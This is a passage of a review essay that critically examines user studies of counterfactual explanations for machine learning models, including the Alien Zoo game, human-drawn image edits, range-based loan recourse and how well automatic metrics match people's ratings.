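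The property that Spreitzer and colleagues call "truthful" doesn't address this problem, since the respondents judged only whether a suggestion made sense. Only running the model can show whether the counterfactual is valid. Testing whether people have understood an explanation requires a task, such as predicting the model's next decision, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them nothing.

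### Two experts per explanation

A favourable result can mean little when the groups are small, as a well-known user test of counterfactuals for images shows. In 2020, Arjun Akula and colleagues published CoCoX, a method that highlights the features of a picture that would have to differ for the classifier to give another label. They compared it with two other counterfactual methods and seven methods of other kinds. They measured how often people agreed with the model's predictions about new pictures and asked how satisfied people were with the explanations. CoCoX came first on both measures. The counterfactual methods also did 30% to 40% better than no explanation.

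Delaney and colleagues praise Akula's team for testing with users but find serious flaws in the design. The study appears to have given each of ten groups a different kind of explanation. One experiment had 20 machine learning experts, or two per group. Each person judged five test pictures, so the experts' result for CoCoX rests on ten answers. The other had 60 non-experts, or six per group.

With only two experts per group, chance alone can produce large differences between groups. Suppose the explanations had no effect and every expert had a 60% chance of agreeing with the model on each picture. With ten answers per group, the best of the ten groups would score about 83% on average, and the worst about 36%. A reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake this gap of 47 percentage points for proof that the best group's method worked.

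The choice of pictures adds to the doubt, because if every group saw the same five, they may have happened to suit CoCoX. The training may also have favoured counterfactual methods. People seem to have been shown 15 pictures with the model's labels and asked to name an alternative class for each, without being told whether they were right. This is good practice for reading a counterfactual but much less useful for reading a heat map. It might explain why the seven non-counterfactual methods did so badly, though not why CoCoX beat the other two counterfactual methods.

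Delaney and colleagues estimate that an experiment with ten separate groups would need several hundred participants. It is hard to recruit that many experts. If the same 20 experts had instead judged all ten methods, with a different set of five pictures for each method and in random order, each method would have had 100 answers instead of ten.

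## Do counterfactuals built to be plausible help people learn or predict?

In 2022, Kuhl and colleagues went beyond ratings and measured how well people did a task when given counterfactuals with or without a plausibility constraint. They expected the constraint to help, though they knew of no earlier user study that had tested this. People given counterfactuals without the constraint did better.

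### Feeding the aliens

The participants looked after a pack of aliens called shubs in an online game. In each of 12 rounds, they made a meal from five plants, using up to six leaves of each. Nobody told them what shubs eat. They started with ten shubs, and the pack grew after a good meal and shrank after a bad one.

Under the hidden rule, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference. Kuhl and colleagues generated artificial data from this rule and used some of it to train a decision tree, a model made of if-then splits. The tree predicted a growth rate between 0 and 2 for each meal, and the game multiplied the pack's size by that rate but never let it fall below two.

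After every second round, the players saw their last two meals, the effect on the pack, and counterfactual meals that would have done better. The "continue" button appeared only after ten seconds, to give them some time to study the feedback. One group saw the closest counterfactuals. The other saw only counterfactuals that were also in the training data, which was how the study defined computational plausibility.

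The two could differ, as in this invented example. Suppose a player serves 1, 5, 3, 0 and 3 leaves of plants 1 to 5. The meal has enough of plant 2 but needs one more leaf of plant 5 to meet the other condition. If the tree has learned the rule, 1, 5, 3, 0 and 4 is a closest counterfactual. If that meal isn't in the training data, the restricted search must find another, such as 2, 5, 3, 0 and 4. The player then sees two changes, although the extra leaf of plant 1 has no effect.

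### The closest counterfactuals came out ahead

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 50 to each group. They excluded 26 for careless or suspicious behaviour, which left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the restricted group for analysis.

The gap between the groups changed during the game (p = 0.017), and by the end the closest group had larger packs. Follow-up tests showed differences in rounds 11 and 12, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.112).

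The t values printed for those two rounds appear to be swapped. Round 11 has t = 4.040 with p = 0.012, and round 12 has t = 2.530 with p < 0.001. A larger t value should come with a smaller p-value and a larger effect, and all the numbers are consistent if the two t values are exchanged.

The p-value for round 11 also appears to be uncorrected. Kuhl and colleagues write that they corrected their follow-up tests for the number of comparisons, but a t value of 2.530 gives p = 0.012 without any correction. Corrected for 12 rounds, it would be about 0.14. The difference in round 12 remains clearly significant after correction, so the evidence from single rounds rests mainly on that round.

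It is also hard to tell when the closest group began to feed its shubs better, because pack sizes compound. A player whose meals produce 20% growth every round ends with 89 shubs, and one whose meals produce 10% ends with 31, even though the gap in meal quality stays the same. A difference in pack size that becomes visible in the last rounds could therefore come from a small advantage the closest group had much earlier.

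After the game, the players marked which plants they thought mattered and which didn't, and rated the feedback. Someone who guessed would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average.

| | Closest group | Restricted group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about relevant plants (of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 | 0.26 |
| Correct answers about irrelevant plants (of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 | 0.64 |
| Feedback was helpful (average rating) | 3.70 | 3.64 | 0.97 |
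| Feedback was usable (average rating) | 3.78 | 3.61 | 0.51 |
| Feedback would help others (average rating) | 3.75 | 3.65 | 0.63 |

None of these differences is significant, and the groups took about the same time to make their choices. The restricted group did better than chance at naming both the relevant and the irrelevant plants, while the closest group did so only for the irrelevant ones. That isn't enough to show that the restricted group knew more, but it was evidently no worse at naming the relevant plants, even though its packs were smaller.

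### Why might the constraint have got in the way?

Kuhl and colleagues offer an explanation based on psychological theories of plausibility. Novices in an invented world have no prior knowledge against which to judge whether an example is realistic, so every meal seems equally likely to them. Counterfactuals from the training data also differ more from the player's own meal. If people judge plausibility by similarity, the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible to players than those from the training data. The researchers add that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that larger differences may be harder to take in.

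The lack of prior knowledge can explain why the constraint didn't help, but not why it did harm, which must be due to the extra distance. The restricted group was no worse at naming the plants that mattered, which suggests that needless changes, like the extra leaf of plant 1, didn't mislead players about them. We also don't know whether players found the closest counterfactuals more plausible, because nobody asked them.

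The design of the data suggests a simpler reason for the lack of benefit. Kuhl and colleagues had expected that seeing typical cases would help players form an accurate picture of the data. But they drew the training data as a much smaller sample from a dataset that contained every possible meal 100 times. There were 32,768 possible meals and 10,922 training cases, so at least two-thirds of the meals were missing from the training data. If the draw was random, the meals in the training data were no more typical of the alien world than those left out.

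In real data such as a bank's records, age, income and time in a job are related, and a counterfactual taken from those records follows the same pattern. The shubs' meals had no such pattern. The experiment could therefore measure how much distance the constraint adds, but it was unlikely to reveal the constraint's benefits.

A fairer test would use a subject that people know something about. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, with an unfamiliar one, chemical safety, in four experiments with 731 people. When the AI's decisions were correct, participants found the explanations more helpful and made more accurate judgements in the familiar subject. When the decisions were wrong, the familiar subject was harder. So prior knowledge affects how well people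 can use an explanation, as Kuhl and colleagues' account requires. But Celar and Byrne compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, not closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, so they didn't test whether a plausibility constraint helps when people know the subject.

### How far does the result reach?

The exclusions in the Alien Zoo are a concern even though Kuhl and colleagues planned the rules in advance. The restricted group lost 16 players and the closest group ten. Four of the 26 had kept serving the same meal although it wasn't working, as a player might after giving up on unhelpful feedback. Another 12 had given only positive or only negative answers in the questionnaire. Many of them were probably answering carelessly, but some may have had strong opinions. Removing those players would make it harder to find a difference in the ratings. The data are public, so others can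 check how much the exclusions matter.

The task also had unusually few constraints. Players could change any plant without affecting the others, whereas a loan applicant can't get younger, and a change in her income also affects her savings. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices exploring something new and want larger studies to confirm the result.

They also tested only one form of plausibility constraint, an exact match with a training case. This is much stricter than preferring dense regions, as Förster and colleagues' search for houses does, and a softer rule might have kept the counterfactuals closer to the original cases. People also may not always favour small changes, since those who draw their own counterfactuals for images tend to make larger ones.

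A later study used the shubs again but did not settle the question of plausibility. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) compared DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals close to the query, with their own method, UFCE, which looks for close counterfactuals within limits set by the user. A control group got no explanations. The study analysed data from 70 people, who had to find a healthy diet on each of three planets.

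Both explanation groups scored higher than the control group, and the UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group (p = 0.022). The DiCE group changed the two irrelevant plants more often, but both groups were about equally good at naming the relevant ones. The first game showed roughly the same pattern, in which the groups differed in their scores but not in their stated knowledge.

However, the scores may not reflect learning. As Suffian and colleagues describe the game, the program computed a counterfactual within the player's limits, showed it to the player and then fed it to the shub. A player could therefore score well because the search worked well, without having understood anything. The two methods also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of plausibility.

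### Ranges instead of exact values

A counterfactual can also be hard to follow because it is too exact. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £36,000, she may wonder whether £35,500 or £37,000 would also have been accepted. Some newer methods therefore return a range of values for each feature.

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ranges help. The researchers trained a model on loan data with four features (the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and its term) and chose 12 applications it had rejected. For each application, a program produced a single counterfactual and a range in which every combination of values would get approval. In one case, the single counterfactual gave an applicant income of $854, and the range for that income was $412 to $1,013.

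The 252 participants, all recruited online, saw either single values or ranges, presented as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. In each of 12 questions, they had to pick the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on an altered application, or say which feature of an approved application could most easily get it rejected again if changed.

People who saw ranges got 9.24 of the 12 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. Random guessing would probably get a little over four right, so people who saw single values did only slightly better than chance. Scores did not differ significantly between tables, sentences and number lines, though people with number lines finished about two minutes sooner than people with sentences.

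The size of the gap is less surprising given what the questions required. The explanation stayed on the screen, so someone with ranges could often answer by checking whether each value fell inside them, as many participants described doing. Those with single values had to guess how close a value needed to be. Of these 125 participants, 45 described judging by nearness, which is unreliable because a nearby application can lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The study is good evidence that ranges contain useful information and that people can read them, but it doesn't show that people would remember any of that information once the explanation was gone.

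It is also weak evidence on whether plausible counterfactuals help, because the comparison was between ranges and single values. The participants' comments are more relevant. VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately included suggestions that go against common sense, such as asking for a larger loan to get approved. They told participants not to rely on their own assumptions about lending and paid a bonus for correct answers. Even so, 69 of the 252 participants questioned why the explanations suggested particular values. One wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense", while agreeing that the reason for the rejection was clear. A few suspected that the lender was predatory.

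These people understood the explanations well enough to find them implausible. A bank could avoid such complaints by filtering out odd suggestions, but this would hide how its model decides, just as leaving out race would. VanNostrand and colleagues' participants mostly wanted a reason for the odd suggestion, but no counterfactual method in the study gave one.

### Better guesses about houses, but not about the AI

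Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested ranges on a harder task and got a much weaker result. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with ten listed features. According to the abstract, the study used a within-subjects design, in which everyone would see every kind of explanation, but according to the methods, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group got no explanation, one got scores for how much each feature had mattered, one got single counterfactuals and one got ranges. The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the AI's predicted price by 50,000.

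In the first part, people saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. The improvement with single counterfactuals was close to significant (p = 0.079), and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Röber and colleagues nevertheless write that their results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other types, which is more than those tests support.

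In the second part, people saw 20 new houses without any prediction or explanation, and guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction. There were no significant differences between the groups, so the ranges shown in the first part didn't measurably help people predict the AI's valuations.

The third part suggests why. People could either let the AI estimate a price or estimate it themselves, and those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own estimates. The ranges may therefore have improved estimates in the first part because they led people to stay closer to the AI's on-screen prediction, not because people learned anything about houses or the model.

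This experiment provides evidence about usefulness but hardly any about plausibility, because Röber and colleagues applied the same realism rules to both kinds of counterfactual. For instance, neither kind could change the postcode or describe a house built after 2024. Using the same rules makes sense when comparing ranges with single values, but it means that no group saw less plausible counterfactuals than another.

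### Liking an explanation and learning from it

The Alien Zoo found a difference in performance but not in opinion, and *Features of Explainability* (2022) found the reverse. In that study, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne tested 127 people on a simulated app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. In training, people judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another got a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group got only the answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

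| | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (summed ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (summed ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted them more, but they were not significantly better at predicting the app's output. Compared with the outcome alone, counterfactuals improved predictions by about four correct answers in 80 but did not significantly increase satisfaction or trust. Measuring only ratings or only accuracy would have missed one of these differences.

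The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Between the training and test phases, people got better at cases that depended on sex or a full stomach, which are categories with two values, but not at cases that depended on units, weight or drinking time, which are continuous. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations can't account for it. Warren, Keane and Byrne suspect that the number of different values makes a feature hard, since drinking time had 60 values in the study and sex had only two.

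Their finding is a reason to prefer counterfactuals that change a categorical feature when there is a choice, but it has little to do with plausibility. Every counterfactual in the study changed a single feature by just enough to cross the legal limit, so the groups did not differ in how believable their explanations were.

Similarly, Celar and Byrne's participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but were no better at predicting the AI's decisions after seeing them. But in a second experiment, where people made their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the AI's, counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

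People's opinions and performance sometimes improve together. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, giving people ranges instead of single values raised their scores on the questions, and their ratings of their own understanding rose from 13.49 to 18.33 out of 25. Across all participants, though, self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only about 24% of the variation in scores. Some of that 24% probably comes from the large difference between the ranges and single-value groups, because the analysis pooled them.

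Flawed questionnaires may explain some of the mismatch in other studies. Kuhl and colleagues point out that nobody had validated their questionnaire on a large scale and that it may have missed small differences. But poor measurement can't easily explain the drink-driving study, in which two groups gave clearly different ratings but were about equally accurate.

Whether counterfactuals help also depends on the task. Celar and Byrne's participants improved their own decisions without getting better at predicting the AI's, and Röber and colleagues' participants improved their own price estimates without learning to predict the AI's. Better decisions may be enough for a doctor who uses an AI system to reach her own diagnosis, but a refused loan applicant needs to predict how the bank's model will treat her next application before she spends a year changing her finances.

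## What counterfactuals do people produce themselves?

In the tests so far, researchers or their programs supplied the explanations, and participants could only rate or use them. People might explain the same decisions quite differently on their own. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that research on the counterfactuals humans create is a helpful guide to using them in AI. Delaney and colleagues applied this idea by having people make their own counterfactuals for a neural network's mistakes, then measuring how much the output of four algorithms differed from these.

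### Correcting a network's mistakes by hand

The researchers trained one network on the MNIST digits and another on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The people who drew the doodles had 20 seconds for each, so some were unfinished. The networks misclassified 107 digits and 447 doodles in their test sets, and the researchers randomly selected 50 of these digits and 30 of these doodles.

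The participants, computer science students in Dublin, saw one picture at a time in a simple editing program. A caption stated, for example, that the picture was a 5 and that the network had labelled it as a 3. The students' task was to edit the picture "to help the program correctly label the image". They could draw, erase or start again.

Forty-two students edited all 50 digits. Half of them got the ordinary instruction, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed. Five more students, given the ordinary instruction, edited the 30 doodles in a pilot study. Together they produced 2,250 pictures.

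Four methods then generated explanations for the same mistakes: Min-Edit, which is Wachter and colleagues' search; CEM-PN, which adds an autoencoder penalty; VLK, which steers the search toward a prototype; and Revise, which regenerates the whole image.

Each method gave at most one counterfactual per picture, whereas the students gave 42 per digit and five per doodle. To make the two comparable, the researchers averaged the students' versions of each picture pixel by pixel and scored the average.

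### Larger edits and clearer pictures

The students changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did, on both L1 and L2 distance. Revise changed them more than the students did on L1 distance and about as much on L2. The pattern was much the same for the doodles, although Revise found no counterfactual for many of them. Students who were told to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than the three methods that stay close to the query.

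The next table gives some of the other scores, with digits first and doodles second. For the confidence score, the researchers ran the network repeatedly with different neurons switched off and averaged its confidence in the correct label. A higher LOF score here means a more ordinary picture, which is the reverse of the usual scale.

| | Confidence in right label | IM1 (lower is better) | LOF score (higher is better) | Value as training examples |
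|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 / 0.34 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 43% / 41% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 43% / 41% |
| VLK | 0.66 / 0.31 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 49% / 46% |
| Revise | 0.33 / 0.16 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 46% / 49% |
| People | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 50% / 56% |

The largest gap is in confidence. Part of it arises because the methods search for a small change, and such a search ends near the decision boundary. That can't fully explain the doodle results. With five classes, the most likely class always gets at least 0.20, so the averages of 0.19 for CEM-PN and 0.16 for Revise mean that some of their doodles got the wrong label in this test.

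For the last column, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each set of counterfactuals and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on prototypes. The students' pictures scored highest, and the researchers took this as a sign that people's pictures are prototypical. On digits, though, the students' pictures were only half as useful as 50 real prototypes, and their accuracy of about 37.8% was barely above the 37.2% for VLK's.

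A direct comparison with prototypes gives better support. The researchers used an algorithm called MMD-Critic to choose the prototypes, which are real pictures that together represent each class well. They counted a counterfactual as similar to a prototype if the network would adjust its weights in much the same way when learning from either. By this measure, the students' pictures were closer to the prototypes than those of any method, for both digits and doodles.

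When the network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, the students added rotor blades. Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK changed a few pixels so slightly that the picture looked the same, and Revise found no counterfactual. When the network mistook an unfinished pizza for a mushroom, the students filled in what was missing. In both studies, participants added pixels more often than they erased them, which fits Byrne's observation that people's counterfactuals tend to add something to a situation.

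Delaney and colleagues cite the LOF scores as further confirmation that people's counterfactuals belong in the new class, but this holds only in comparison with Min-Edit and CEM-PN. VLK and Revise both had better LOF scores than the students on digits and doodles, and Revise also beat the students on IM1 for doodles. If the students' pictures are the standard, then LOF is a poor way of finding pictures like them, while trusting LOF means accepting that the students' pictures weren't the most plausible.

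### Helping a program or explaining its mistake?

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on prototypes to ones that barely cross the decision boundary. But they didn't ask participants which pictures they preferred, and several features of the task could have led people to make large, typical edits regardless of preference.

The instructions people were given may partly explain why their counterfactuals differ from those machines produce. A student asked to help a program recognise a 5 should draw an unmistakable 5, but a student asked to explain why the program saw a 3 might change only the stroke that caused the confusion, since redrawing the rest would hide which part mattered. In the abstract of the journal version, Delaney and colleagues propose an analysis based on "explanation goals" to account for the difference between people and machines.

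The students also had no way to find the decision boundary. A search can query the network after every step and stop as soon as the label changes. The editing program, as the researchers describe it, gave no such feedback, so a careful student would change more than necessary to be safe. A pen is also less precise than a search, which can shift hundreds of pixels by an invisible amount. The result for the group told to edit minimally therefore shows only that people don't produce minimal edits with this tool, and they may still have been trying to.

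The network had misclassified every picture in the experiment. A 5 that the network reads as a 3 is still a 5, so the student only has to make it look more like a typical 5. Most counterfactual explanations have to turn a case into something it isn't. If a bank's model refuses an applicant who really would have defaulted, the counterfactual must describe someone different from her. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still aim for a typical example in such cases or would make the smallest change needed.

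The choice of participants may also matter. Computer science students are likely to know that classifiers learn from clear examples, and they had read in the caption that the program needed help. Five students are also too few to show how much people differ in the way they edit doodles.

The finding that people make large edits is safe even though the drawings were averaged. If two students each fill in ten blank pixels, in different places, each edit has an L1 distance of 10 and an L2 distance of 3.2. Their average has 20 half-filled pixels, which gives the same L1 distance but an L2 distance of 2.2, so the researchers may have understated the size of the edits on L2 distance. The finding about prototypes is less secure, because averaging 42 drawings keeps the strokes that most students made and fades out one student's odd line. The average may therefore be more typical than most of the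 drawings in it. It also mixes the two instruction groups. Delaney and colleagues have published their data, so others could score the drawings one by one.

We can't tell which counterfactuals people would accept just from the ones they produce. Someone who would draw a full set of rotor blades might accept a picture with only one. Making a counterfactual can also be harder than understanding one. Delaney and colleagues cite a study by Lucic, Haned and de Rijke in which people were less accurate when they had to introduce a counterfactual change than when they had to predict an outcome.

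Delaney and colleagues also review a larger experiment, in which Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook had 1,150 people draw doodles for a classifier that explained its answers with other people's drawings. When the classifier was wrong, drawings from the intended class improved people's understanding, but drawings from similar classes, which served as counterfactuals, did not. A counterfactual evidently isn't useful just because a person made it. However, the system chose which drawings to show, and it could show examples from three other classes at once, which may have confused people.

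### People's edits to texts

People have produced much larger collections of counterfactuals for text, mainly to provide better training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired online workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and the reverse. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Other workers edited pairs of short sentences to change whether the second followed from the first. The finished datasets contain the work of 518 people.

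*CREST* (2023), which introduces a method for generating counterfactual texts, compares these edits with those of several programs. One of them, MiCE, masks parts of a text, uses a language model to fill the gaps, and searches for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's output. The next table gives its results in that comparison. Edit size is roughly the share of the text that changed, and the last column gives the share of texts that a separate classifier labeled as intended.

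| Text | Who edited it | Size of edit | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (about 184 words) | people | 0.14 | 93% |
| | MiCE | 0.20 | 72% |
| Sentence pairs (about 7.5 words) | people | 0.42 | 94% |
| | MiCE | 0.35 | 76% |

On film reviews, people made smaller edits than the program designed to minimize edits. On the sentences, they made larger edits than the program did, but the gap of 0.07 is only about half a word in a text of seven or eight words.

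Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, found something similar in 76 film reviews from another collection. People changed 15% of the words on average and MiCE changed 18%, but only about 30% of the words that people changed were also changed by MiCE. The comparison favours agreement, because Ross and colleagues included only reviews in which the human edit had also changed the model's prediction.

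People and programs may change different words because their edits serve different purposes. The human editors were trying to change the review's meaning, whereas MiCE is designed to change the model's output. In one example, an enthusiastic review ended with a score of 7/10. MiCE changed the score to 4/10 and left the praise alone, and the model then classed the review as negative. A sensible editor would not change the review that way, but the edit helped to reveal a fault in the model, which relied heavily on numerical scores. A method that copied people's edits would probably have missed this fault.

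Treating human counterfactuals as the correct answers is a problem because people edit according to what they know about reviews or helicopters, and they usually don't know what the model has learned. Their counterfactuals can show what a believable alternative looks like, but not whether it is valid.

*CREST* also includes a small test of whether other people accept human-made counterfactuals. Two people rated 50 film reviews and two others rated 50 sentence pairs. They found the human versions more natural and more convincing as examples of the new label than the versions by MiCE and CREST. However, the programs apparently masked half of each text for this test, so the raters were comparing human edits with heavy machine edits. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether people like small changes.

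All these editors had to produce a counterfactual, but in ordinary life people can explain things in other ways. In an experiment on self-driving cars, Bramley, Lucas and Albrecht (2024), among others, sorted explanations into three kinds. Someone could say that a car slowed down because its sensors detected a cyclist (mechanistic), that it slowed down to let the cyclist pass (teleological), or that it would have kept its speed if the road had been clear (counterfactual). An experiment that allows only edits can't show how often people would choose a counterfactual explanation.

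### Why did closeness help in the Alien Zoo?

The students' large edits suggest that people want typical examples, whereas the Alien Zoo study suggests that they do better with small changes, since players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with more aliens. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because neither group in the Alien Zoo saw especially typical meals. Both results could hold in at least three ways.

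People may use prototypes only when they have them. The students knew what a helicopter looks like, so they could draw toward a clear goal. Players start the game without knowing what a typical good meal for a shub looks like, and Kuhl and colleagues also suspect that this lack of knowledge mattered. This explanation fits the results of both experiments, but neither varied how much the participants knew.

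Another possibility is that closeness means something different in images and in tables. A player can read "one more leaf of plant 5" at a glance, but nobody can see a small change to hundreds of pixels. Suppose drawing a helicopter's rotor changes 40 blank pixels by 1 each, which gives an L1 distance of 40. Changing 200 pixels by 0.02 each gives a distance of only 4, so it counts as ten times closer. In a list of the helicopter's parts, adding the rotor is a single change.

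Delaney and colleagues similarly suggest that people minimise differences in meaning rather than in pixels. If that is right, the students did make sparse counterfactuals, and the two experiments agree. The researchers didn't count how many parts the students changed, so this remains a conjecture. The text studies offer some indirect support. Words are units that people can read, and workers told to avoid unnecessary changes made edits about as small as a program's, while students given a similar instruction for digits did not. But the two tasks also differed in their tools and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the medium.

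The third explanation is that producing a counterfactual and learning from one are different tasks. A player trying to find out which plant matters benefits from a meal that differs in only one plant, while a student who wants a network to recognise a helicopter benefits from adding everything a helicopter should have. If so, a person might draw a typical example and still learn more from one close to the original.

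A survey in which people chose between explanations, rather than producing their own, complicates this. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) reports that online respondents had no universal preference for one method, but leaned toward counterfactuals farther from the original case, which they saw as a more detailed plan of action. The paper describes the survey as exploratory, and wanting a detailed plan isn't the same as wanting a prototype. But the result shows that people who produce their own counterfactuals aren't the only ones who favor larger changes.

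None of these studies tests the three explanations against one another. The most direct test of the third would be to show the students' drawings to one group of new participants and minimal but visible edits of the same pictures to another, then compare how well each group predicts the network's next mistakes. To test the first, one could teach some players what shubs usually eat before the game begins, then compare close meals with typical ones.

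## Can automatic scores or language models predict people's judgements?

Researchers who can't run a user test for every method need a computed score that matches people's judgements. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Felix Liedeker, Basil Ell, Philipp Cimiano and Christoph Düsing asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven common scores. Most of the scores were almost unrelated to the ratings. Other researchers have since fitted models to people's answers or asked language models to rate counterfactuals, with better but uneven results.

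### Seven scores and five questions

The counterfactuals described mushrooms, people at risk of obesity and heart patients. All came from the prototype search that had failed on more than half its test cases. The researchers chose 30 counterfactuals about mushrooms and 30 about obesity that covered the range of the seven scores. For heart disease, they used all 25 that the search had found.

Each participant saw 12 counterfactuals, shown as tables with the changed features highlighted, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no").

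The seven scores included sparsity and proximity. Another, closeness, was the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training cases. Diversity measured how unrelated the changed features were to each other, and completeness measured how far the counterfactual changed the features that had most influenced the model.

The oracle score brings in a second classifier, trained separately, and multiplies the probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that the two classifiers give to the counterfactual's new class:

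$$\text{oracle score}=p_1\times p_2$$

The trust score compares distances to real cases:

$$\text{Trust}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the average distance from the counterfactual to the three nearest training cases in its predicted class. The researchers calculate the same average for every other class, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the smallest of these. A trust score above 1 means that the counterfactual is closer to its predicted class than to any other, not that people trust it.

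The table applies both scores to three invented mushrooms that the model classifies as edible.

| | Ordinary | Disputed | Bizarre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "edible", first classifier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "edible", second classifier | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Oracle score | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average distance to nearest edible mushrooms | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Average distance to nearest poisonous mushrooms | 4 | 3 | 20 |
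| Trust score | 2.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The oracle score is the same for the mushroom the classifiers disagree about and the mushroom both weakly accept. The trust score depends only on a ratio, so a mushroom unlike any real one can score as well as an ordinary one.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average of the five ratings (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in that average. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

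Correlations were larger within individual datasets, but their signs differed between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Some of these results are probably due to chance. Seven scores, six ratings (the five questions and their average) and three datasets make 126 correlations, and about six of those would reach the usual 5% significance level even if the scores were unrelated to the ratings. The change of sign for diversity is less likely to be due to chance. Even if its correlations were only −0.38 and 0.37, the weakest values in those two ranges, a difference that large between two sets of 30 counterfactuals would occur by chance well under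 1% of the time.

The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, fitting five kinds of model to each. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. For heart patients' counterfactuals, the best random forest used three scores to predict satisfaction and reached an R² of 0.33, but picking the best of 127 results overstates how well the model predicts.

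### Which end of the scale was good?

The signs are difficult to interpret because low ratings meant "yes". The paper doesn't mention reversing the ratings, and its averages suggest it didn't. Understandability had the lowest average of the five qualities, 1.87. This makes it the best-rated quality on the original scale, which is believable for a simple table with highlighted changes. If the ratings had been reversed, people would have found the explanations less understandable than satisfying.

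Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But on the original scale, a negative correlation with the number of changes would mean that more changes went with answers closer to "definitely yes". On that scale, the trust score's correlation of 0.307 would also mean that counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings.

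They may have reversed the ratings for the correlations but not for the table of averages. Unless someone checks the data, we can tell from the study how strong the correlations were, but not whether people liked the explanations that scored well. The main conclusion holds either way, because a correlation near zero stays near zero when the ratings are reversed.

### What the study could have missed

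With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. The researchers argue that a score would need a large correlation to be worth using in place of people, which seems right. But the measured correlation of zero for heart disease is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.4, positive or negative.

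The test of combinations was even less sensitive. For heart disease, each model learned from 20 counterfactuals and predicted the other five. Under standard assumptions, a linear model with seven scores and 20 training cases should do worse than guessing the average unless the scores truly explain more than about 40% of the variation. Liedeker and colleagues found that adding scores beyond three or four made predictions worse, and took this as a sign that the scores don't complement one another. But with so few cases, predictions would probably have got worse even if the scores did complement one another.

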